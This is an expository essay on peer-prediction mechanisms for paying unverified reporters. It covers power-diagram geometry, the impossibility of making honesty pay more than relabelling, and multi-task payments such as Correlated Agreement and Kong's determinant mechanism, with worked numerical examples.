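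The outcome is better if the payer asks for the probability of a triangle and deducts the squared difference between the two answers. Each player's best answer is then the average answer they expect from the other. If Amanda starts honest, she says 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other states. Ben's best reply is 0.467 in states 1 and 2, and 1 in state 3. Amanda then replies with 0.467 in state 1 and 0.689 in the others, Ben replies with 0.570 in states 1 and 2 and 0.689 in state 3, and so on until both say 0.60 in every state. Waggoner and Chen prove that this chain of replies always ends at the common-knowledge average, but that no output agreement mechanism ensures the same for the median or the most likely value. They don't claim that real players reason this way.

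Even 0.60 only repeats what everyone believed at the start, so the payer learns nothing about the state. Output agreement is more useful for questions that most people can answer. A payer who wants specialist answers could pair specialists with each other, since the name of the woodcock may be common knowledge among birdwatchers.

### A map of beliefs

Paying reporters when their labels match a peer's elicits honest labels in some cases, including the running example. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) shows exactly when this kind of payment can work in mechanisms that ask each reporter for one label about one item and compare it with one peer's label.

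With two labels, a reporter's belief is a single number, the probability p that her peer will say "good". The expected payment for each report is a straight line in p. If each report is best for some beliefs, the two lines cross at one point, where both reports have the same expected payment. "Good" is the better report on one side of that point and "bad" on the other. Under the peer-prediction payments of the running example, the lines cross at about 0.60, halfway between the two forecasts of 0.769 and 0.429. If the payer rewards matching reports instead, they cross at 0.5.

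The payer doesn't need to know the reporters' beliefs exactly. In the running example, honesty is strictly best for anyone whose belief is above 0.60 after seeing good and below 0.60 after seeing bad. Reporters can be wrong by up to 0.17 in either direction, and they can disagree with each other. Peer prediction therefore requires less than Faltings suggested when he wrote that all reporters must have the same beliefs.

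With three labels, a, b and c, a reporter's belief about which label her peer will give is a point in an equilateral triangle with one label at each corner. The closer the point is to a corner, the more likely she thinks that label is. If she is paid a fixed amount for matching her peer, the triangle divides into three equal kite-shaped regions that meet at the centre, one for each label she could report. Suppose she saw c and gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25. Her belief lies in the region for b, so she will say "b". If the probabilities of b and c were swapped, she would honestly say "c".

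Mathematicians call such a division a *power diagram*. Each label has a point, called its *site*, and a number, called its *weight*. A belief belongs to the label for which the squared distance from the belief to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the label with the nearest site. Each label's region is called its *cell*, and a larger weight makes the cell larger.

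Frongillo and Witkowski prove that every payment table produces a power diagram and that every power diagram comes from some payment table. For a given report, let v be the list of payments, one for each label the peer might give, and let p be the list of probabilities the reporter assigns to those labels. Take v as the site and its squared length as the weight. Then

‖p − v‖² − ‖v‖² = ‖p‖² − 2(p · v).

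The last product is the expected payment for the report, and ‖p‖² is the same for every report, so the report with the smallest value on the left has the highest expected payment. To get payments from a diagram, the payer takes each site's weight minus its squared length and adds half of that to each of the site's coordinates.

Honesty is therefore strictly best exactly when the belief that follows each signal lies inside that signal's own cell. This is impossible when two signals lead to the same belief, which is the failure of stochastic relevance again. But different beliefs are not always enough if the payer is unsure which world she is in. Suppose a reporter who saw good believes 0.9 in one world and 0.3 in another, while a reporter who saw bad believes 0.6 in both. Each belief still reveals which signal the reporter saw, but any payments that make "good" the best report at 0.3 and 0.9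 also make it best at every belief in between, including 0.6. The payer could still get the label by asking for the forecast instead and paying with a strictly proper scoring rule.

Cells must be convex, and even straight edges may not be enough. Suppose one straight cut across the triangle separates the beliefs for a from the rest, and a second cut, ending at the first, separates b from c. Where a borders b on the first cut, the two reports must pay the same on average, and because expected payments are linear, they must pay the same along the whole cut. The same argument applies to a and c where they border each other. Then b and c must also pay the same along the first cut, but they should do so only along the second, so no payment table can produce this division.

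The payer can use what she knows about the reporters to place the cells. In an example from Frongillo and Witkowski's *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, the cells meet at a baseline of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for labels a, b and c, instead of at the centre. The best report is then the label whose probability has risen furthest above its baseline. Suppose a reporter sees c and now gives the three labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If she were paid for a match, she would say "a", but with the new baseline she says "c", because its probability has risen the most, by 0.083, even though it is still the least likely label. These payments make honesty the best choice for people who see something rare, provided that the payer chooses a suitable baseline.

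Frongillo and Witkowski show that if the payer knows only that each reporter thinks her own label is her peer's most likely one, the payer must pay a fixed amount for a match, apart from a bonus or fine that depends only on the peer's report. The payer can still increase the fixed amount to encourage effort.

### When reporters choose what to learn

So far we have assumed that reporters already have their signals. If they must first decide whether to look, the payer has to reward both looking and honesty, and reporters have no reason to do either if the signal doesn't help them predict their peers' reports. An expert who can tell excellent from good won't spend time doing so if her report will be compared only with laymen's. Raising the payments doesn't help, because looking still adds nothing to what she can expect to earn.

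In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) study what a researcher can still learn in such a situation. The researcher wants to know how much people would value a new product if they understood it. People don't know their own values at first, but each can learn hers at some finite cost, and perhaps learn about other people's too. The researcher doesn't know how values are distributed or what people can find out. He can recruit and pay as many people as he likes, and he wants to learn a *statistic*, meaning the population average of some function of people's values, such as the average value or the share of people who would buy at a given price.

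Their first theorem is that he can't be sure of learning anything. If he requires the correct statistic in every equilibrium as the number of people grows, he can elicit only statistics that are the same in every possible world. This is true even if some people always learn their values for free.

The second theorem uses a weaker standard. Some equilibrium must reveal the statistic, and no equilibrium may give a larger average squared error than if nobody could learn anything. By this standard, he can elicit only the average value, or that average multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so he can't elicit the share of people who would buy at a given price.

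Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be $10 or −$10, independently of everyone else's, and learning it costs $50. Nobody will pay that to decide whether to buy, or to predict other people's answers, since people's values are unrelated. So everyone is willing to pay $0, the average of the two values and the true population average. But if everyone knew their own value, half would buy at $5. If the possible values were $2 and −$2, people would still answer $0, but nobody who knew their own value would buy at $5. People know which case they are in, so the researcher could ask them and punish everyone if their answers differed, but they could all avoid punishment by naming the same wrong case.

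Camara and colleagues elicit the average with a survey and a bet. In the survey, each person states the most she would pay for a product. The researcher then draws a random price and sells her the product at that price if her stated value is higher. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price, so she does best to state what she currently thinks the product is worth to her. The bet comes before the survey. She predicts the average of the others' answers, and the researcher pays her according to a proper scoring rule.

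If people's values for a product depend on something that affects everybody, such as whether it works, a respondent who learns her own value can better predict the others' answers. Large enough bets make learning it worthwhile if she expects the others to learn theirs. Otherwise she has no reason to learn her own, so there is also an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. In the better equilibrium, people keep learning until their remaining errors are almost uncorrelated. Such errors cancel out in the average of a large group, but not in the share of people who would buy.

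The bet gives people a reason to learn, but only the sale makes them honest. A payer who buys labels usually has nothing similar to sell, because a labeller who calls an item excellent isn't affected by the item afterwards. The payer therefore has to use the comparison with peers both to get labellers to learn and to keep them honest.

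## Can honesty be made to pay more than swapping the labels?

Even if every reporter has a reason to look at the items, they can all look carefully and then say "bad" for good and "good" for bad. We have seen that a pair who does this earns exactly as much as an honest pair with a worse batch of items. But the two pairs have different batches, so a payer might still hope to make honesty pay more than swapping on whichever batch the reporters actually have.

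In the running example, both reporters see good on 50 percent of items and both see bad on 20 percent. The worse batch is its mirror image, with these two figures exchanged. Suppose the payer adds a $1 bonus whenever two reporters both say "good". To avoid tempting anyone to say "good", she gives each reporter the bonus for a match between two others. The average bonus per item is then:

| | Everyone is honest | Everyone swaps |
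|---|---|---|
| **Running example** | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| **Mirror image** | $0.20 | $0.50 |

The bonus pays more for honesty in the running example and more for swapping in the mirror image. If the payer gives the bonus for any match instead, it comes to $0.70 for both honesty and swapping in both worlds. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that for any mechanism the payer uses without knowing the information structure, there is some world in which swapping earns each reporter at least as much as honesty.

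### The proof

The theorem covers any number of labels and any one-to-one relabelling π. Applying π to all the signals in an information structure Q gives another information structure, π(Q), which Kong and Schoenebeck call a *permuted prior*. Each combination of relabelled signals has the same probability in π(Q) as the original combination has in Q. In the running example, swapping the labels gives the mirror image, and swapping them again restores the original.

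A reporter who relabels acts as an honest person would after seeing the relabelled signal in the relabelled world. If the payer asks only for a label, she reports the relabelled one. If the payer also asks for a forecast, she must relabel that too. In the running example, if a swapper saw good, she forecasts "bad" with probability 0.769.

Let H(Q) be a reporter's average payment in world Q if everyone is honest, and let R(Q) be her average payment if everyone relabels. The first step is to show that R(Q) = H(π(Q)).

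A reporter who sees σ in world Q and relabels it gives the same report as an honest reporter who sees π(σ) in world π(Q). They also have the same beliefs about the other reports. For the relabeller, whose peers also relabel, the chance that a peer will say "bad" is the total chance of the signals that the relabelling turns into "bad", which equals the chance that an honest peer sees "bad" in π(Q). The two scenarios are indistinguishable, so they have the same expected payments, and one is an equilibrium exactly when the other is. Therefore, a mechanism that makes honesty a strict equilibrium in every world also makes relabelling a strict equilibrium in every world.

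For the second step, suppose that honesty paid strictly more than relabelling in every world. Then

H(Q) > R(Q) = H(π(Q)).

The same must hold in the world π(Q), so H(π(Q)) is greater than H(π(π(Q))), and so on. But repeating a relabelling eventually restores the original labels. The swap does so after two rounds, which gives

H(Q) > H(π(Q)) > H(Q).

No number is greater than itself, so the assumption was false.

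With more labels, the cycle can be longer. Suppose the labels are a, b and c, and the reporters say "b" for a, "c" for b and "a" for c. The payer gives them $3 each for agreeing on "a", $2 for agreeing on "b", $1 for agreeing on "c" and nothing for disagreeing.

| | Both see a | Both see b | Both see c | Honest pay | Relabelled pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First world** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
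| **Second world** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | $1.50 | $1.30 |
| **Third world** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $1.30 | $2.00 |

Relabelling in each world pays the same as honesty in the next, with the first world following the third. Honesty therefore pays 50 cents more than relabelling in the first world and 20 cents more in the second, but 70 cents less in the third. These differences would add up to zero whatever the payments were, because each payment for honesty in the cycle is also the payment for relabelling in another world. So a payer who considers all the worlds in a cycle equally likely can't make honesty pay more than relabelling, even on average.

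Kong and Schoenebeck don't assume a common prior here. They calculate each reporter's expected pay from her own beliefs, so the world in which relabelling pays at least as well as honesty may differ from one reporter to another. In a companion paper, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), they assume a common prior and apply the same argument to the group's total pay, so there must be a world in which relabelling doesn't lower that total.

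The proof also works when everyone uses a strategy other than honesty. No strategy can always pay strictly more than its relabelled versions, unless relabelling leaves it unchanged. Relabelling leaves honesty unchanged only if the honest answer doesn't depend on the signal, in which case the payer has nothing to elicit.

### When only one reporter swaps

The theorem also lets each reporter use a different relabelling. Suppose one reporter in the running example swaps her labels while her peer stays honest. Their reports have these probabilities:

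| | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter says "good"** | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| **Reporter says "bad"** | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Two honest film critics with opposite tastes could produce the same table. If the payer can't rule out such critics, she can't always pay the reporter more for being honest than for being the only one to swap the labels.

If the payer asks only for labels, she can't even make honesty strictly best in both worlds. A reporter who sees good in one world has the same beliefs about what an honest peer will report as a reporter who sees bad in the other.

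Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by assuming a *symmetric prior*, meaning that exchanging the reporters leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Exchanging them in the table above would turn 0.20 into 0.50, so no honest pair with a symmetric prior could have produced that table. The assumption therefore rules out only one reporter swapping the labels, but it doesn't rule out both doing so, because the relabelled world is still symmetric.

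The one exception is when good and bad are equally common and there are only two reporters, because the one-sided swap then also produces a symmetric table. In that case, the payer needs either to know that the reporters' signals tend to agree or to add a third reporter. A third reporter helps because a lone swapper would tend to disagree with two people who tend to agree with each other, which is impossible under a symmetric prior.

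Symmetry is a strong assumption, because it rules out a pair in which one referee is stricter than the other. To exclude the critics with opposite tastes, the payer only has to know that any two reporters' signals tend to agree. But this doesn't exclude the joint swap either, since two reporters who both swap labels agree as often as before.

### What the payer gains by knowing the information structure

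The payer can do better if she knows which world she is in. With two labels and two reporters who have a symmetric prior, honesty earns each reporter more than the joint swap by

(P(both see good) − P(both see bad)) × (pay for agreeing on "good" − pay for agreeing on "bad").

Swapping the labels doesn't change how often each kind of disagreement occurs, so payments for disagreement don't affect whether honesty pays more than swapping. To make honesty pay more, the payer must pay more for agreement on the label that honest reporters more often agree on.

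In the running example, the method of Miller and colleagues pays more for honest reporting than for swapping the labels. It pays 0.131 more for agreement on "good" than for agreement on "bad", so honest reporting earns 0.3 × 0.131 = 0.039 more than swapping (0.799 against 0.760).

Swapping the labels isn't even an equilibrium under these payments. A reporter who saw bad thinks a swapping peer will say "good" with probability 0.571. Her expected payment is 0.716 if she also swaps and says "good", but 0.735 if she truthfully says "bad".

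If the payer is wrong about which label is more common, the same method pays more for swapping than for honesty. Suppose she sets the payments for the mirror image, but the reporters are in the running example. Swapping is then a strict equilibrium that pays 0.799. Honesty pays 0.760 and isn't an equilibrium, because a reporter who saw bad does better by saying "good" if her peer is honest.

Kong and colleagues work out when the joint swap is an equilibrium for a payer who knows the information structure. With two labels and signals that tend to agree, they find that Miller and colleagues' method always has between seven and nine equilibria. These always include honesty and the two constant answers, and most of the others involve random reporting. Whether they include the joint swap depends on the belief at which both reports pay the same.

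In the running example, a swapper expects her peer to say "good" with probability 0.231 if she saw good and 0.571 if she saw bad. For swapping to be her best choice, "bad" must pay more at the first probability and "good" must pay more at the second, so the two reports must pay the same at some probability in between. Under the squared-error payments, they pay the same at about 0.60, which is above that range, so swapping is not an equilibrium. If the payer instead gives $1 for any match, they pay the same at 0.5, and swapping is an equilibrium that earns 70 cents, the same as honesty. Knowing the information structure therefore helps only if the payer uses it to set the payments.

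A payment table can also stop the swap from being an equilibrium and still pay swappers more than honest reporters. One of the tables that Kong and colleagues propose, fitted to the running example, gives each reporter $1 if both say "bad", 63 cents if both say "good" and nothing if they disagree. Honest reporters earn 52 cents on average, and swappers would earn 63. But a reporter whose peer swaps does better by always saying "bad", so the swap isn't an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues compare honesty only with other equilibria, so they leave out the swap. A group that could force its members to keep to the swap would still earn more than an honest one.

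### When full knowledge doesn't help

Suppose both reporters see good with probability 0.35, both see bad with probability 0.35, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.15. Swapping the labels leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the payer can't tell honest reporters from swappers even if she knows the probabilities exactly. The method of Miller and colleagues pays 0.79 on average in either case. A swapper who sees good reports bad, and expects the same reports from another swapper as an honest reporter who sees bad expects from another honest reporter. Any payments that make honesty an equilibrium therefore make swapping one too. Kong and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem.

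A third reporter can sometimes help. Suppose five in seven restaurants satisfy 70 percent of their customers and the rest satisfy nobody, with customers' experiences independent at any given restaurant. The reports of any two honest customers then have the probabilities above. But three honest customers all say "good" 24.5 percent of the time and all say "bad" 30.5 percent of the time. If everyone swaps the labels, these two figures are reversed. A payer who knows the figures can give each customer a $1 bonus whenever three others all say "bad". Each customer then earns six cents more on average when everyone is honest than when everyone swaps.

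This works because the restaurants' satisfaction rates are not spread symmetrically around 50 percent. If restaurants that satisfy 70 percent of customers were as common as those that satisfy 30 percent, and likewise for every other such pair of rates, swapping the labels would not change the probability of any combination of reports, however many customers reported, so no payment could favour honesty over everyone swapping the labels.

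### Payments that tie in every world

For a payer who doesn't know the information structure, the theorem guarantees only that honesty fails to pay more than swapping the labels in some world. Honesty could still pay more in every world she actually encounters. For example, with the bonus for agreeing on "good", honesty pays more wherever honest reporters agree on "good" more often than on "bad".

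Some payments give honesty no advantage over swapping the labels in any world. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payments for two reporters who label several items. It requires the expected payment to obey the *data processing inequality*, which means that neither reporter can raise it by applying a rule to change her labels, whatever the information structure. Swapping the labels is one such rule and swapping them back is another, so neither can raise the expected payment. It must therefore be the same before and after the swap, even if only one reporter swaps.

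A payer who adopts this requirement will never pay more for swapped labels than for honest ones, but she can't pay less for them either. Kong and Schoenebeck consider the best she can hope for, without knowing the information structure, to be paying the same for honesty and relabelling and strictly less for everything else. Their Disagreement Mechanism, which also requires forecasts, achieves this among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy.

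### Honesty can still be a strict equilibrium

The theorem compares what whole groups earn, so a payer can still give each reporter a strict incentive to be honest when the others are. She may not need to know the exact information structure to do so. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) shows this for people who compare pairs of items, such as two products or two answers from a language model.

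The payment scheme assumes that the items look alike in advance and that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more often. The payer doesn't have to know how good the items are or how often people make mistakes.

The first of three reporters compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. So if the second reporter prefers C to B and the third prefers A to C, the payer gives the first reporter $2 for preferring A to B and fines her $2 for preferring B to A. If the second and third reporters both give the opposite answers, the payer swaps the reward and the fine. Otherwise the payer neither rewards nor fines the first reporter.

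Suppose all six orders of the items are equally likely and everyone sees the true order. If all three report honestly, the first reporter earns $2 whenever C comes between A and B, which happens a third of the time, so she earns 67 cents on average. If she lies while the others are honest, she loses 67 cents on average. But if all three reverse their answers, she again earns 67 cents on average. Since each order is as likely as its reverse, even a payer who knows all the probabilities can't detect the reversal.

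A payer can also make some other kinds of coordination harder. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask people to rank several items and pay them for each pair that they and a peer put in the same order. If everyone sees the same numbered list, they can all copy its order and agree perfectly. The payer can stop this by shuffling the list separately for each person. In this setting, honesty pays at least as much as any strategy that doesn't depend on the items' numbers.

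However, people can reverse their own rankings without a common list. Suppose one person's honest ranking is A, B, C and another's is A, C, B. They agree on two of the three pairs. If both reverse their rankings, they report C, B, A and B, C, A, and they still agree on two.

### Would reporters really swap?

Kong and Schoenebeck believe the tie between honesty and relabelling does little harm. They call relabelling "unnatural" and "risky", and note that it takes as much effort as honesty. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) takes the same view. It describes markets that pay people for their forecasts even if the outcome is never known, and proves that these markets have an equilibrium in which everyone swaps the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The paper calls this equilibrium "exceedingly unlikely".

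Suppose the payer in the running example gives $1 for any match, and a reporter thinks her peer will swap with probability r. She expects 0.7 − 0.4r dollars if she is honest and 0.3 + 0.4r if she swaps, so swapping pays more only if r is above 0.5. Even if she is certain her peer will swap, she expects only 70 cents from swapping, the same as if both were honest. When swapping together pays the same as being honest together, a group that tries to swap risks earning less and has no chance of earning more.

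The argument about effort is also good, because people who want to avoid work can give constant answers without looking at the items, but swappers have to look. Swapping is also harder to learn from other people's answers. Players in the experiment by Gao and colleagues saw summaries of one another's claims. They could easily recognise a constant answer in these summaries, but not a swap, because the claims didn't show which candy each player really had.

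Coordinating on a relabelling is harder when there are more labels and when people can't talk to each other. With five labels, there are 119 relabellings besides honesty, and people who haven't spoken are unlikely to choose the same one. With two labels, the only relabelling is to swap them, and a group that can talk will find "say the opposite" about as easy to agree on as "always say good".

These arguments are weaker if reporters care about what the payer does with the labels. Suppose the referees on a panel all want strong papers to fail because those papers compete with their own. If honesty and the joint swap pay the same, even a slight interest in the outcome makes swapping worthwhile. Miller and colleagues would scale up the payments to outweigh such interests. That deters a referee from swapping while the others are honest, but it doesn't deter the whole panel from swapping together,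 because the difference in pay between honesty and the joint swap is still zero after scaling.

People can also reverse their answers without meaning to. If a form asks for a rating from 1 to 5 without saying which end is best, most people may read the scale the opposite way from what the payer intended. Each of them reports honestly by their own reading, and nobody has to coordinate, but the payer records the best items as the worst. Relabelling seems unnatural only because people already agree on what "good" and "bad" mean. They may not agree on what a number on a scale means, or what labels such as "type 1" and "type 2" mean.

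The argument about effort also does not apply to every kind of misreporting that looks like honesty. Reporters who all base their answers on a shared cue, such as the length of a text, could avoid the work of judging the text.

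## Does asking about many items help?

Most of the payments so far are based on one item at a time. But a payer who buys labels usually needs hundreds of them, so she can count how often each combination of reports occurs. If the two reporters in the running example honestly label 1,000 items, both will say "good" for roughly 500 of them, both will say "bad" for roughly 200, and each kind of disagreement will occur about 150 times. The payer can learn these proportions without knowing the information structure in advance, as long as each item is an independent draw from that same structure and reporters can't tell the items apart until they look at them.

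We can use the counts to detect reporters who ignore the items. Someone who always says "good", or who tosses a coin, says "good" at the same rate for items her peer calls good and items he calls bad. But if she swaps the two labels, her reports are as closely related to her peer's as an honest reporter's would be. If both reporters swap, the counts look like those from two honest reporters labeling a worse batch.

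### Agreement beyond chance

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment rule that uses several items, each with two possible labels. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that the rule works and extends it to more than two labels. The payer picks an item that both reporters have labelled and gives each of them $1 if their labels match. She then picks two other items, one labelled by the first reporter and one by the second, and takes back $1 from each reporter if those two labels match. Labels on different items can match only by chance, so the reporters earn, on average, the amount by which their agreement exceeds chance.

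Honest reporters in the running example agree on 70 percent of items. Their labels on two different items match with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. They earn 15.5 cents on average from the difference between these two rates.

| | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 0.700 | 0.545 | $0.155 |
| **Both swap** | 0.700 | 0.545 | $0.155 |
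| **Both always say "good"** | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| **One honest, one tosses a coin** | 0.500 | 0.500 | $0 |
| **Only one swaps** | 0.300 | 0.455 | −$0.155 |

Reporters who always said "good" earned more than honest ones under the peer-prediction payments, but here they earn nothing. Constant answers are still an equilibrium, but a group that can choose between them and honesty now has a reason to choose honesty.

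The other items also give the payer a baseline, which is how often the peer says "good" in general. In the two worlds described earlier, a reporter thinks her peer will say "good" with probability 0.429, after seeing bad in the running example and after seeing good in the other world. No payment for labels on a single item can make honesty strictly best in both. With several items, the payer can compare 0.429 with the baseline. In the running example the peer says "good" for about 65 percent of items, so a match on "good" is less likely than usual and the reporter does better by saying "bad". In the other world he says it for only about 35 percent, so she does better by saying "good". Honesty is a strict equilibrium in both worlds, although it earns only 5.5 cents in the other world.

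The penalty in the last row of the table depends on Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumption, as described by Kong and Schoenebeck, that each item has a correct label and every reporter sees that label at least half the time. This implies that honest reporters tend to agree. The two honest film critics with opposite tastes would break this assumption. They would lose 15.5 cents on average, and either could gain 15.5 cents by swapping the labels while the other stayed honest. So the payer can fine the lone swapper only by assuming beforehand that the reporters are not like these critics.

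### Labels that people confuse

With more than two labels, paying for agreement can reward people for blurring distinctions. Suppose reporters sort photographs of apes, monkeys and leopards, and sometimes mistake apes for monkeys:

| | Peer sees ape | Peer sees monkey | Peer sees leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporter sees ape** | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Reporter sees monkey** | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
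| **Reporter sees leopard** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Two honest reporters agree on 76 percent of photographs, compared with 37.5 percent expected by chance, and earn 38.5 cents. If they both call every ape a monkey, they agree on 92 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and earn 42 cents.

This works because a reporter who sees an ape thinks her peer is more likely than usual to say "monkey" (0.32 instead of 0.25). Shnayder and colleagues prove that the payment keeps its good properties if seeing one label always makes every other label less likely than usual, and loses them otherwise, at least when the two reporters are interchangeable. They checked this condition on 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work, and it held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of the questions with more. Someone who gives an essay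 two points out of five has good reason to expect a one or a three from the next grader.

Their remedy, the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, counts two labels as a match if honest reporters give them to the same item more often than they would by chance. "Ape" and "monkey" therefore match, and honest reporters earn 42 cents without blurring the two labels. The payer needs to know which pairs of labels match, but not the exact probabilities.

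Shnayder and colleagues prove that this mechanism is always *informed truthful*, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than any combination in which at least one reporter ignores her signals. The proof uses the difference between how often each pair of signals occurs and how often it would occur by chance. Honest reporters are paid, on average, the sum of the positive differences, which is the most that any strategies can earn. In a table of these differences, every row and column adds up to zero, so a reporter who ignores her signals gets zero on average.

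But a strategy that loses information may pay as much as honesty. In the example, "ape" and "monkey" match the same labels, so a reporter earns 42 cents whether she is honest, calls every ape a monkey, or swaps the two names. Shnayder and colleagues consider informed truthfulness good enough in practice, because people who have already looked have no reason to lie. Their argument is weaker if telling an ape from a monkey takes a second, closer look, because the reporter earns nothing extra for it.

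A payer who knows all nine probabilities still can't fix this by choosing a different payment for each pair of labels. Honesty pays more than a lone swap of "ape" and "monkey" only if the two payments for naming the same primate add up to more than the two for naming different ones. It pays more than calling both animals "ape", and more than calling both "monkey", only if the same-primate payments add up to less. The problem doesn't arise on a typical five-point scale, where a one matches ones and twos, a two matches ones, twos and threes, and no two grades match the same set. In the online courses, Correlated Agreement could separate all the grades in about half of the 104 questions.

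A payer who doesn't know which labels tend to occur together can estimate this from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the items in half and use the pattern in each half to set the payments for the other. Reporters can't gain by distorting the estimate, because they can't earn more under any other pattern than they earn by reporting honestly under the true one. With few items, the payer may still get the pattern wrong by chance. In the running example, she needs about 35 items to have a 98 percent chance of seeing that the reporters tend to agree.

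This version does not use the assumption that penalised the lone swapper. If one reporter swaps labels, the payer sees that the two reporters disagree more often than they would by chance, concludes that opposite labels go together, and pays them 15.5 cents for disagreeing.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck explain these payments as measures of *mutual information*, meaning how much one person's reports help to predict the other's. One such measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and chance frequencies of each pair of labels. In the running example, each of the four differences has size 0.0775, so the measure is 0.155, which equals Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment to honest reporters. If one reporter swaps the labels, all four differences change sign but not size, so the measure is still 0.155.

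Relabelling doesn't change the measure, because it only moves the numbers to different cells of the table and the measure adds up all the cells regardless of their names. Other strategies mix the contents of different cells, so a positive difference may cancel a negative one, and the total can fall but never rise. No reporter can therefore raise the measure by misreporting, whatever her peer does. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, though relabelling does equally well. An honest reporter loses nothing even if her peer swaps his labels or has the opposite tastes, but she is safe from his choice of names only because the payer ignores names.

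However, the payer can only estimate the true probabilities from the reports she sees. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof of dominance assumes infinitely many items. With only a few, unrelated answers can look related by chance. Suppose the payer has two items and applies the measure above to the proportions she observes. Two people who answer by tossing coins would earn 12.5 cents on average, while honest reporters in the running example would earn 12.25 cents.

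To avoid this, the payer needs a payment whose average exactly equals her chosen measure. If a payment uses a fixed number of items, its average is a polynomial in the probabilities of the reports, because the probability of any particular record is a product of those probabilities. Shannon's mutual information, the best-known measure, contains logarithms and is not a polynomial. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) points out that no payment based on a fixed number of items can therefore match it exactly.

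### The determinant payment

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that is a polynomial. It uses the *determinant* of the table of report probabilities, which for two labels is

P(both say "good") × P(both say "bad") − P(only the reporter says "good") × P(only the peer says "good").

In the running example, the determinant is 0.50 × 0.20 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0775 when both reporters are honest. Each reporter's strategy multiplies it by the chance that she says "good" after seeing good minus the chance that she says "good" after seeing bad. This factor is 1 for an honest reporter, 0 for one who ignores her signals, 0.5 for one who tosses a coin whenever she sees bad, and −1 for one who swaps the labels. The determinant is therefore −0.0775 if one reporter swaps and 0.0775 if both do. Kong's expected payment is proportional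 to the square of the determinant, which is about 0.006 whether neither, one or both of them swap.

With two labels, the payer needs at least four items, which she divides into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both reporters call the same item good and the other bad, −1 if each calls one item good and the other bad but they disagree on which is good, and 0 if either reporter gives both items the same label. The payer multiplies the two scores. In the running example, each pair scores 0.20 − 0.045 = 0.155 on average, twice the determinant. Since the pairs are independent, the average payment is 0.155², or 2.4 cents if the stake is $1.

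She needs two pairs because squaring the score of a single pair would reward people merely for using both labels, which coin tossers do slightly more often than honest reporters. The same method works for any number of labels if each group contains at least as many items as there are labels. It also works when people have opposite tastes. In an example from Kong, two people mostly disagree on 11 yes-or-no questions. The two groups of questions have determinants of −6 and −4, and their product, 24, is positive.

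This payment requires no knowledge of the information structure, but it is very noisy. Honest reporters in the running example get nothing 94 percent of the time, win the stake about 4 percent of the time and lose it almost 2 percent of the time. If looking at an item costs a reporter ten cents, the stake must be almost $17 to cover the cost of looking at four items. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, a stake of $1.29 would cover the cost of the two items each reporter has to label.

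With more labels, merging any two of them makes the determinant zero. In the photograph example, a reporter who calls every ape a monkey earns nothing, whereas Correlated Agreement would pay her in full. But a reporter also earns nothing, even for telling leopards from primates, if her peer can't tell apes from monkeys and calls both "monkey".

Aznag and colleagues study payments whose average is zero for unrelated reports and which neither reporter can ever raise on average by changing her labels. They show that with two labels, any such payment needs at least four items, unless its average is always zero. With two labels, reports are unrelated whenever the determinant is zero, so the average payment must be zero then too. Because the average is a polynomial, it must therefore be a multiple of the determinant. The determinant changes sign when one reporter swaps her labels, but the average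 payment can't, so the average must be a multiple of the determinant's square. The square involves products of four probabilities, which take four items to estimate. With four or five items, Kong's measure is the only one possible, apart from its scale. Other measures become possible from six items on. Aznag and colleagues also found the least noisy way to estimate Kong's measure from any fixed number of items.

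### Putting the names back

Each payment rule that needs no assumption about how the signals are related pays a lone swapper the same as an honest reporter. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the payer can't tell which label belongs to which of the two piles described earlier, no mechanism for many items can make honesty strictly best in every world she considers possible.

The two film critics illustrate the proof. Suppose the payer knows only that their tastes are either alike or opposite, and that one critic is always honest. If the other swaps when their tastes are opposite, their reports have the same distribution as two honest critics' with similar tastes. So the following pairs of average payments are equal, however many films they review:

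- swapping when tastes are opposite, and honesty when tastes are alike;
- swapping when tastes are alike, and honesty when tastes are opposite.

If honesty pays strictly more than swapping when tastes are alike, it must therefore pay strictly less when tastes are opposite.

The proof assumes that a reporter uses the same strategy for every item. It covers only relabellings, because she has to be able to undo the strategy. She can't undo a merger of two labels, which is why Kong's payment can penalise merging in every world where the determinant isn't zero.

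With two labels, knowing that the signals tend to agree is enough. In the photograph example, the payer needs to know more than which labels occur together, because exchanging the rows for "ape" and "monkey" would leave that pattern unchanged. She also needs to know, for instance, that two people who see the same animal are more likely to agree on its name than to confuse it with another.

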